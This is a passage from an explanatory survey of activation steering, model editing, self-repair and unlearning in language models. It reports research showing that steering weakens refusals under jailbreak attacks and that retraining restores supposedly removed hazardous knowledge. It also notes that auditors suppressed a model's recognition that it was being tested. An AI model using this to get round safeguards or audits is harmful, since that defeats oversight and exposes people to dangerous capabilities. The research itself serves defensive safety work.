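The forecasts were worse at predicting the size of effects. Picking the behaviours that tend to change under any steering identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecasts did. A developer could use both methods to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

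The ratings are also less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. A second language model's ratings largely matched the first's, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, the agreement met the researchers' standard for only four.

### Steering within a capability budget

Raj's limits on lost accuracy, which he calls budgets, trace out a behaviour-capability frontier: the largest change in a behaviour that each budget allows. What has to stay within the budget is the lower end of the confidence interval on the worst of his three tests. An invented example for candour shows how this works:

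| Multiplier α | Gain in candour (points) | Worst plausible change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 9 | −2.1 |
| −1.5 | 13 | −4.4 |
| −2 | 15 | −7.0 |

The developer can gain 4 points of candour with a budget of one point, 9 with a budget of three, and 13 with a budget of five.

In the real experiments, fewer than half of the nonzero settings passed on new questions when the limit on lost accuracy was one point, and about three quarters passed when it was three or five. The settings that failed did so mainly because they lost too much accuracy. Even with the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour. Over all the settings, the behavioural gains averaged 12.5 points when Raj selected them and 12.4 on new questions.

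A setting can fail the one-point limit even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose steering changes 90 of 1,500 answers, 45 from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval is slightly more than one point below zero, so the setting fails. The largest drop was often on MMLU for Llama 3.1 and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for the other models.

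The three-point budget applied only to the three tests, so it did not protect other abilities. Settings that met it during selection lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10.24 points. This may be because these problems take several steps, and an error in any step can spoil the answer. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes ten steps without error 82% of the time, but this falls to 66% if it gets each step right 96% of the time. Each result rests on just 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear loss on their own, so the average is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

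Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, rose by 6.63% on average and tended to rise more with stronger steering. In Llama 3.1, a few steered answers never ended. Requiring a steered model to pass a set of tests therefore protects only the abilities those tests measure, so a developer who cares about mathematics has to include it in the tests.

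### The 29-feature study and later forecasts

Sparse features were supposed to reduce side effects by separating concepts that a steering vector mixes. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published a few months after Golden Gate Claude, was an early attempt to measure whether they do. Anthropic steered 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics. At steering factors between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge whichever feature the researchers steered. Outside that range, accuracy dropped sharply.

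Features affected more than their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%. The model may represent the two political positions as related because people who hold one often hold the other.

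A feature for considering multiple perspectives had a broad but welcome effect, reducing bias scores in all nine categories without lowering accuracy on the same questions. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions had side effects similar to those of features, whereas SteerScope's results were more favourable to prompting. Anthropic estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question, so it could have missed small effects.

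More recent work looks for features with few side effects before anyone steers them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added 300 features to the activations of each of four small or medium-sized models, one feature at a time. He measured two things:

- Stability is high if the feature changes the model's output scores in the same way in every context.
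- Collateral is the number of other features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output.

He then tried to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how many other features point in similar directions and how strongly the feature directly promotes particular words. In all four models, these predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature was active. The predicted number of later features affected had a rank correlation of between 0.38 and 0.63 with the measured number.

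No single warning sign predicted collateral well in every model. In GPT-2, features with many close neighbours affected more of the later features. A feature's direct effect on the output words was the better predictor in Pythia and Llama 3.1, and the length of its encoder weights was the better predictor in Gemma 2. When Duan used the predictions to choose new features, his choices in GPT-2 had less collateral and were more stable. In Pythia they were more stable but had no clear advantage in collateral. In Llama they had about a quarter less collateral than the features he predicted to be worst, but were no more stable.

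These results could save a developer from testing many poor candidates, but they don't measure behaviour directly. A feature can disturb many later features without making an answer ruder or less accurate, or disturb only a few and change the answer completely.

### Side effects on safety

Some side effects matter much more than others, and an average over 67 behaviours gives no extra weight to dangerous ones. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, concentrated on seven areas related to safety, covered by 17 datasets. They used five steering methods on three small models to make the models answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They define entanglement as

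entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

over all the datasets outside the area they were steering. Squaring gives large changes more weight, but the result can still look small. If one of 16 scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, the entanglement is only 20/4 = 5. An improvement also counts as much as a loss.

The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, and in moral and political judgements. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. A developer who ran only reasoning tests would have missed most of the side effects.

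The direction of a side effect could also depend on the model. Reducing hallucination made Gemma choose left-leaning opinions more often and Llama choose right-leaning ones. A gate that steers only on relevant prompts usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects. But it worked badly for bias, probably because questions about bias are too similar to ordinary requests for the gate to distinguish. Even with a gate, steering Llama not to contradict the text it was given made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

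Ong and colleagues cite several other studies, including the audit *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), as evidence that steering for harmless purposes can weaken safety.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, explain how a safety test can miss this. They divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
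- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay the same.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours still stay the same on unusual inputs, including attacks.

Their example is a model that refuses too much. It declines to explain how to make a prop knife for a play, and the developer wants it to help with that but still refuse truly harmful requests. They tested five steering methods on four models, with training examples or constraints meant to preserve justified refusals. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests before and after steering with a difference between averages:

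| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Requests with an attack, before | Requests with an attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97 | 93 | 55 | 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 88 | 86 | 60 | 44 |
| Llama 3B | 95 | 87 | 92 | 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44 |

On plain requests, the side effect looks small or even beneficial, but under attack the models lose 15 to 28 points. Another method tried to protect justified refusal by making the direction for unnecessary refusal orthogonal to it, but Llama 8B still lost 25 points under attack. General abilities mostly survived, although one trained method cut Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points.

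Fine-tuning may also affect specificity. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against social stereotypes in models with and without fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotypes as intended in the models without fine-tuning, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, perhaps because fine-tuning had concentrated the activations in fewer directions. If so, the chat models that developers most want to control could be harder to steer without side effects than the models they were built from.

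### Erasing a cat and damaging a tiger

Side effects on related concepts are easier to see in image generators. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Erasing "cat" should also remove "kitten", which is nearly the same concept, but the model should still be able to draw a tiger or a cheetah.

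They erased ten such objects with five methods and used an image classifier to check whether new pictures showed what the prompt asked for. The table gives the average percentages. Low numbers are better in the first two columns, and high numbers are better in the third.

| Method | Erased concept | Synonyms and close variants | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
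| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

Erasing a concept also affects related concepts, though less so the more distant they are. MACE lowers accuracy by 71 points on the erased concept, 53 on its synonyms and 19 on similar concepts. UCE does the least damage to similar concepts, but leaves the erased one recognisable in more than 40% of pictures. Stronger erasure doesn't always do more damage to similar concepts, since Receler removes far more of the erased concept than ESD with almost the same damage.

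Artistic styles were harder to separate. After Receler erased one painter's style, accuracy on similar painters fell from 69.0% to 22.8%. The behaviours most similar to flattery are probably warmth, tact and encouragement, so someone trying to erase flattery would need to check those before mathematics.

### General ability after thousands of edits

Side effects that are negligible after one change can accumulate over many. When Meng and colleagues measured the locality of ROME, they started each edit from the original model, so their scores do not include this accumulation. A company that corrects facts every day would have to edit the same model repeatedly.

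Liu and colleagues, whose rescaling method keeps edited weights from growing, also tracked general language ability during their long run of edits to Llama 3 8B, using short tests such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With four earlier editing methods, the scores fell almost to zero, typically within 4,000 edits, even though none of the edits concerned grammar or reasoning.

This can happen because the weights grow. A larger matrix adds larger vectors to the residual stream, even when the prompt has nothing to do with the edited facts. Liu and colleagues recorded activations on 1,000 other factual prompts. The activations had shifted and spread out after 100 edits with MEMIT, and much more after 500. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they learned to process.

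Rescaling kept the activations close to their original range. Most language scores stayed stable through the whole run, though a test of recognising paraphrases declined noticeably. How much the remedy helped depended on the editor. These are the approximate numbers of edits before editing quality collapsed:

| Editor | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
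| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | more than 21,000 |

Rescaling did not weaken single edits much, so the improvement doesn't come only from each edit changing less. But MEMIT still collapsed after 1,500 edits, which suggests that the length of the new values is only part of the problem. Many neighbouring facts also still changed with rescaling, and preserving general ability is a weaker achievement than preserving those facts.

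### Several interventions at once

Each row in the table by Ong and colleagues comes from steering one behaviour alone. If the effects simply added up, a developer could use the table to plan combinations. Suppose one unit of thoroughness steering raises thoroughness by 1 and uncertainty disclosure by 0.4, while one unit of disclosure steering raises disclosure by 1 and lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Turning on both gives +0.5 for thoroughness and +1.4 for disclosure. To get +1 for each, the developer solves

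a − 0.5b = 1

0.4a + b = 1

and finds a = 1.25 and b = 0.5. The switches are no longer independent, but a program could make this correction automatically.

The correction becomes impractical when two switches do nearly the same thing. Suppose steering initiative raises initiative by 1 and the number of examples by 0.9, while steering examples raises the number of examples by 1 and initiative by 0.9. Raising initiative by 1 without adding examples then takes a strength of a = 5.3 on the initiative switch and b = −4.7 on the examples switch, each about five times the normal strength. Switches are rarely usable at such strengths. With only about five effective dimensions for some 50 switches, a developer who wanted to set many of them separately would often face this problem.

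Combining pushes also brings their total strength closer to the limit a model can tolerate. If each push is 0.2 times the typical activation length and all are at right angles to each other, two add up to 0.28 times that length and ten add up to 0.63 times. Ten pushes in the same direction would add up to twice the typical length.

In practice, the effects of several switches don't always add up either, because later layers are nonlinear. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), cited by Ong and colleagues, reports that traits still interfered with each other after their steering vectors were made orthogonal. In the experiments on steering tokens, adding activation vectors for two behaviours almost never satisfied both requests, although some of those vectors may also have failed on their own. Changes to the weights can interfere too. The four adapters worked worse together than separately,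 although GRAM's four modules combined well.

The number of answers needed to test combinations directly grows quickly. Fifty switches form 1,225 pairs. Testing each pair in one joint setting, with 96 prompts and four answers per prompt, would take about 470,000 answers, nearly four times as many as a full table of single effects. Testing every group of three in the same way would take about 7.5 million.

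## Does a behaviour that is switched off stay off?

Even a switch without side effects is of limited use if the behaviour comes back. Other parts of the network may compensate for the change while the model is running, or further training may restore what the developer removed. For example, reinforcement learning made Qwen3 reason again in its non-thinking mode, although nobody was trying to bring that behaviour back.

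### Self-repair in later layers

Suppose a developer finds an attention head that promotes "Yes" whenever the user has stated an opinion, and deletes it. Later layers may then promote "Yes" more strongly, an effect researchers call self-repair, so the model keeps some of its tendency to agree with the user.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether later layers compensate when an earlier one is disrupted, using a model with 7 billion parameters that was completing factual sentences. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle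 of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and could teach it to keep backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's own contribution

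If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling, without other components making up for the missing head. Before computing the final scores, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions end up larger.

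A single deletion can be misleading, as a small circuit in GPT-2 shows. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads produce much of this preference, yet, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes, removing them changes the margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each alone and adding up the effects.

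Gong and colleagues treat the eight heads as dormant backups, which a developer may be unable to recognise until the main heads are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for "Yes", and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, so the net effect is +2. Deleting the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. It looks as if the neuron has started to compensate for the missing head, although it follows the same rule before and after the deletion.

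To tell a backup from such a counterweight, they varied the signal in steps instead of deleting it. A part that switches on should do nothing new until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The neuron in the example has own = 0 and γ = −1. In four chat models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components followed such a line, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths not used to fit them. In GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads were counterweights.

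Counterweights are easier to anticipate than dormant backups, so developers would benefit if Ahmad and colleagues are right. Anyone with the weights can compute the alignment between what the main neuron writes and what a later component reads, and this alignment predicted the size of γ with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Finding dormant backups requires removing the main parts first and then testing everything else again. But the experiments cover names, facts and true-or-false verdicts, and none tested whether flattery returns after a part responsible for it is removed.

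### Recovery while steering continues

A steering vector adds something to the stream instead of removing a part, and the network does not seem to sustain the effect on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at later ones. It found no evidence that the effect of the early addition quickly became self-sustaining. A developer therefore has to keep steering, and a model can sometimes recover even while it is being steered.

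In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question to see whether they would recover. They chose strengths that spoiled most first attempts without making the text incoherent. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while they pushed its activations towards human body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

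Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart its answer, so it need not detect the steering itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening of an answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

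It is harder to explain why the model then stays on topic, since the push continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared how relevant the steered text was after three different openings:

| Text before the steered passage | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own corrected answer | 54.5 |

Any on-topic text helps, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the better context that the correction's wording provides, or from other internal mechanisms that the correction activates.

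The researchers also found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that distinguished answers matching their question from answers to a different question. Holding these features at zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce restarts. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself wandering had a far larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7%. Text in the prompt can therefore work against a steering vector as well as against another instruction.

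For now this is a small problem for steering, because fewer than 4% of the answers recovered in this way. The tests also made recovery unusually easy to trigger. An answer about body positions is obviously wrong for a question about probability, but a model steered from flattery to candour stays on topic and has no glaring mistake to correct. However, McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the question without saying so.

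### Are larger models harder to steer?

Only one of those five models recovered often, and it was the largest, but it also differed from the others in its training. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared three models from one family. They steered refusal with contrastive activation addition and fitted a curve to the largest effect y in a model with x billion parameters:

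y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points, so this one is poor evidence about other sizes. Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect. They left stronger pushes, and pushes at several layers, to later work.

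A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a similar decline in Google's Gemma 3 models. The experimenter asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered the models towards "owl", using the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk". The experimenter also gave the models five simple programming problems to check whether the steering had damaged them. The usable range runs from the steering strength that changes the answer to the strength that spoils the programming. This range narrowed as the models grew, and the largest ones had no usable range because they became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, one of them about Sydney and Canberra, gave the same pattern in the three smaller models.

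Commenters objected that the experiment used the simplest form of steering and very few questions. One recommended steering at more layers, and reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters. False facts may also be unusually hard to steer, because a larger model may recall a well-known fact through more layers and with more redundancy. The experimenter largely accepts that this explains why steering was difficult at all, but still worries that it was more difficult in larger models. Better methods might work on larger models, but developers would then depend on finding new ones for each generation.

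Other results suggest the opposite. Billa compared Pythia models of different sizes on 23 groups of concepts. His measure classed 5 groups as steerable in the model with 160 million parameters and 9 in the one with 6.9 billion, and the average effect of steering more than tripled. This may be partly because the smallest models hardly represent some of the concepts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that steering restored good behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B after a system prompt had told them to be dishonest or dismissive. Two methods that adjust the push to the current activation also avoided the repetition that built up over long conversations under a constant push.

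Size alone therefore does not determine whether steering works. It may be much easier to strengthen a disposition a model already has from training, such as honesty, than to make the model contradict something it has learned well. If so, steering is less likely to work for auditors trying to make a model treat a test as real than for developers who want candid answers.

### The relearning test

A change to the weights doesn't have to be reapplied each time the model runs, but further training may undo it. Prompting doesn't always show whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on the material targeted for removal fell from 78.9% to zero. Reworded questions and a jailbreak recovered almost nothing, but further training brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

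The relearning test gives the model this further training, then questions it on the removed knowledge. Its weakness is that the training may simply teach the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the removed facts into two groups that can't be inferred from each other. For example, knowing when one organisation was founded doesn't help anyone guess when another was. They train the model on the first group and test it on the second. If it now answers correctly about the second group, the information must still have been in its weights. Suppression usually covers both groups in the same way, so undoing it for one tends to undo it for the other.

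They also define deletion exactly. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate what remains with a ratio:

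recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the second group. If the unlearned model reaches 70% and the original 80%, the recovery rate is 88%. Complete deletion would not bring the rate to zero, because a model that guesses among four options still scores 25%, which here gives 31%.

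For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested method that preserved the model's other abilities, so most of the information was hidden rather than deleted. Testing a method on facts that researchers added to the model shortly before removing them can make the method look more durable than it is. A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because different retraining might still have recovered the facts.

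Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard unlearning method cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology to 26%, about the level of guessing. Three passes of retraining raised it to 51%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that even training on harmless data restored the unlearned knowledge in most of the models tested. A company that unlearns a topic and then fine-tunes the model for customer service could therefore accidentally undo its own work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers still understand little about why these methods are so fragile.

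### Data filtering as the standard

Filtering a topic out of the training data leaves no hidden knowledge to recover, so it is the natural standard for lasting removal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged documents that might concern biological threats. One version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% to 9% of the documents. In another, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

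The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. This is a demanding test because the text contains the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics.

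Removing text worked better than trying to replace it with errors. Adding documents with deliberately false biology did not make the models clearly more resistant, and their scores on the hazardous questions often rose. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs the model itself could make use of this weakness by letting only trusted users connect the model to a library of sensitive papers. This would turn the knowledge on for those users without storing it in the weights.

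Detaching GRAM's modules made relearning about as hard as filtering did, but both require the developer to act during the original training. Flattery is also a harder target for either method because it involves no large body of specialist facts, and a fairly small number of examples might be enough to teach it again.

### Attempts to make later removal last

Developers of existing models need a way to remove knowledge that is already there. Suslik and colleagues suspected that relearning is easy partly because erasure leaves traces in the token embeddings, which their method EMBER edits. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B on a few paragraphs about each erased topic and asked multiple-choice questions again. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over 18 topics:

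| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 37 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27 | 52 |
| RMU | 23 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22 | 47 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29 | 35 |

The original model scored 84%, and guessing would score 25%. EMBER barely changed RMU's score after erasure but changed it a lot after relearning. EMBER combined with SNMF held up best, regaining only about six points on both this model and a smaller Gemma model. It is unclear whether this combination would withstand retraining for as long as the filtered models did. EMBER also edits only English tokens, so a topic may remain accessible in other languages.

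Another approach makes the network harder to teach. Ordinary unlearning makes the unwanted answers less likely but does not limit the gradients that could make them likely again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block those gradients. In many models, each unit of a feed-forward block has a gate, which computes u = w · h from its weights w and its input h and then applies a function called SiLU. The gradient for w is

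gradient = c × SiLU′(u) × h

where c depends on the rest of the network and SiLU′ is the slope of the function. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.03 at u = −5 and about −0.0004 at u = −10. A gate with a strongly negative u therefore learns almost nothing from the example.

In this method, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on texts about the forbidden topic and records which gates rise most. She then trains the original model to push those gates far below zero on such texts, suppress the unwanted answers and preserve ordinary ones.

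Li and colleagues tested this on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using different documents for the defence and for the later retraining. After retraining, the protected model answered 34.1% of questions on hazardous biology correctly, compared with 65.4% for the model without a defence and 34.8% for RMU, the best competing method. On cybersecurity questions, the protected model scored 30.2%, the model without a defence scored 43.8%, and the best competing method, which was not RMU, scored 31.1%.

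The margins over older methods are tiny, and the retraining lasted only 150 updates. RMU also held up here but failed badly in the tests by Suslik and colleagues, so this retraining was probably too mild to show which defences last. The seal was also partial. In one small model, the average slope of the selected gates on forbidden texts fell by only about 24%, whereas the method aims to bring it close to zero.

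In a separate test, Li and colleagues tried to stop models from learning new facts about invented authors. When the defence and the retraining used different facts about the same authors, the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, learned about as much as an undefended one. When both used the same facts, its score for reproducing the answers fell from 91% to 45%. A developer who cannot foresee the retraining data would be closer to the first situation. Harmless fine-tuning, which people need to adapt a model for other purposes, still worked in the three smaller models they checked.

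### Uses that need persistence

Switching off a behaviour for research can be temporary. When Anthropic's auditors suppressed test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they needed the effect to last until the end of each scenario but no longer, and they wanted the original model back afterwards. If test recognition returns unnoticed halfway through an audit, the auditors may conclude that it made no difference when they had not removed it.

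A company that reduces flattery in its chatbot needs the change to last through long conversations. But it keeps control of the weights, so it can apply a steering vector or repeat an instruction in every conversation, and test the behaviour again whenever it retrains the model.

It is much harder to promise that a freely downloadable model cannot help with dangerous virology. The developer cannot reapply a safeguard or recall the copies, and the people who most want the knowledge have a strong reason to retrain the model. Filtering the training data has the best evidence of surviving long retraining, but a filtered model can still use papers that a user supplies.
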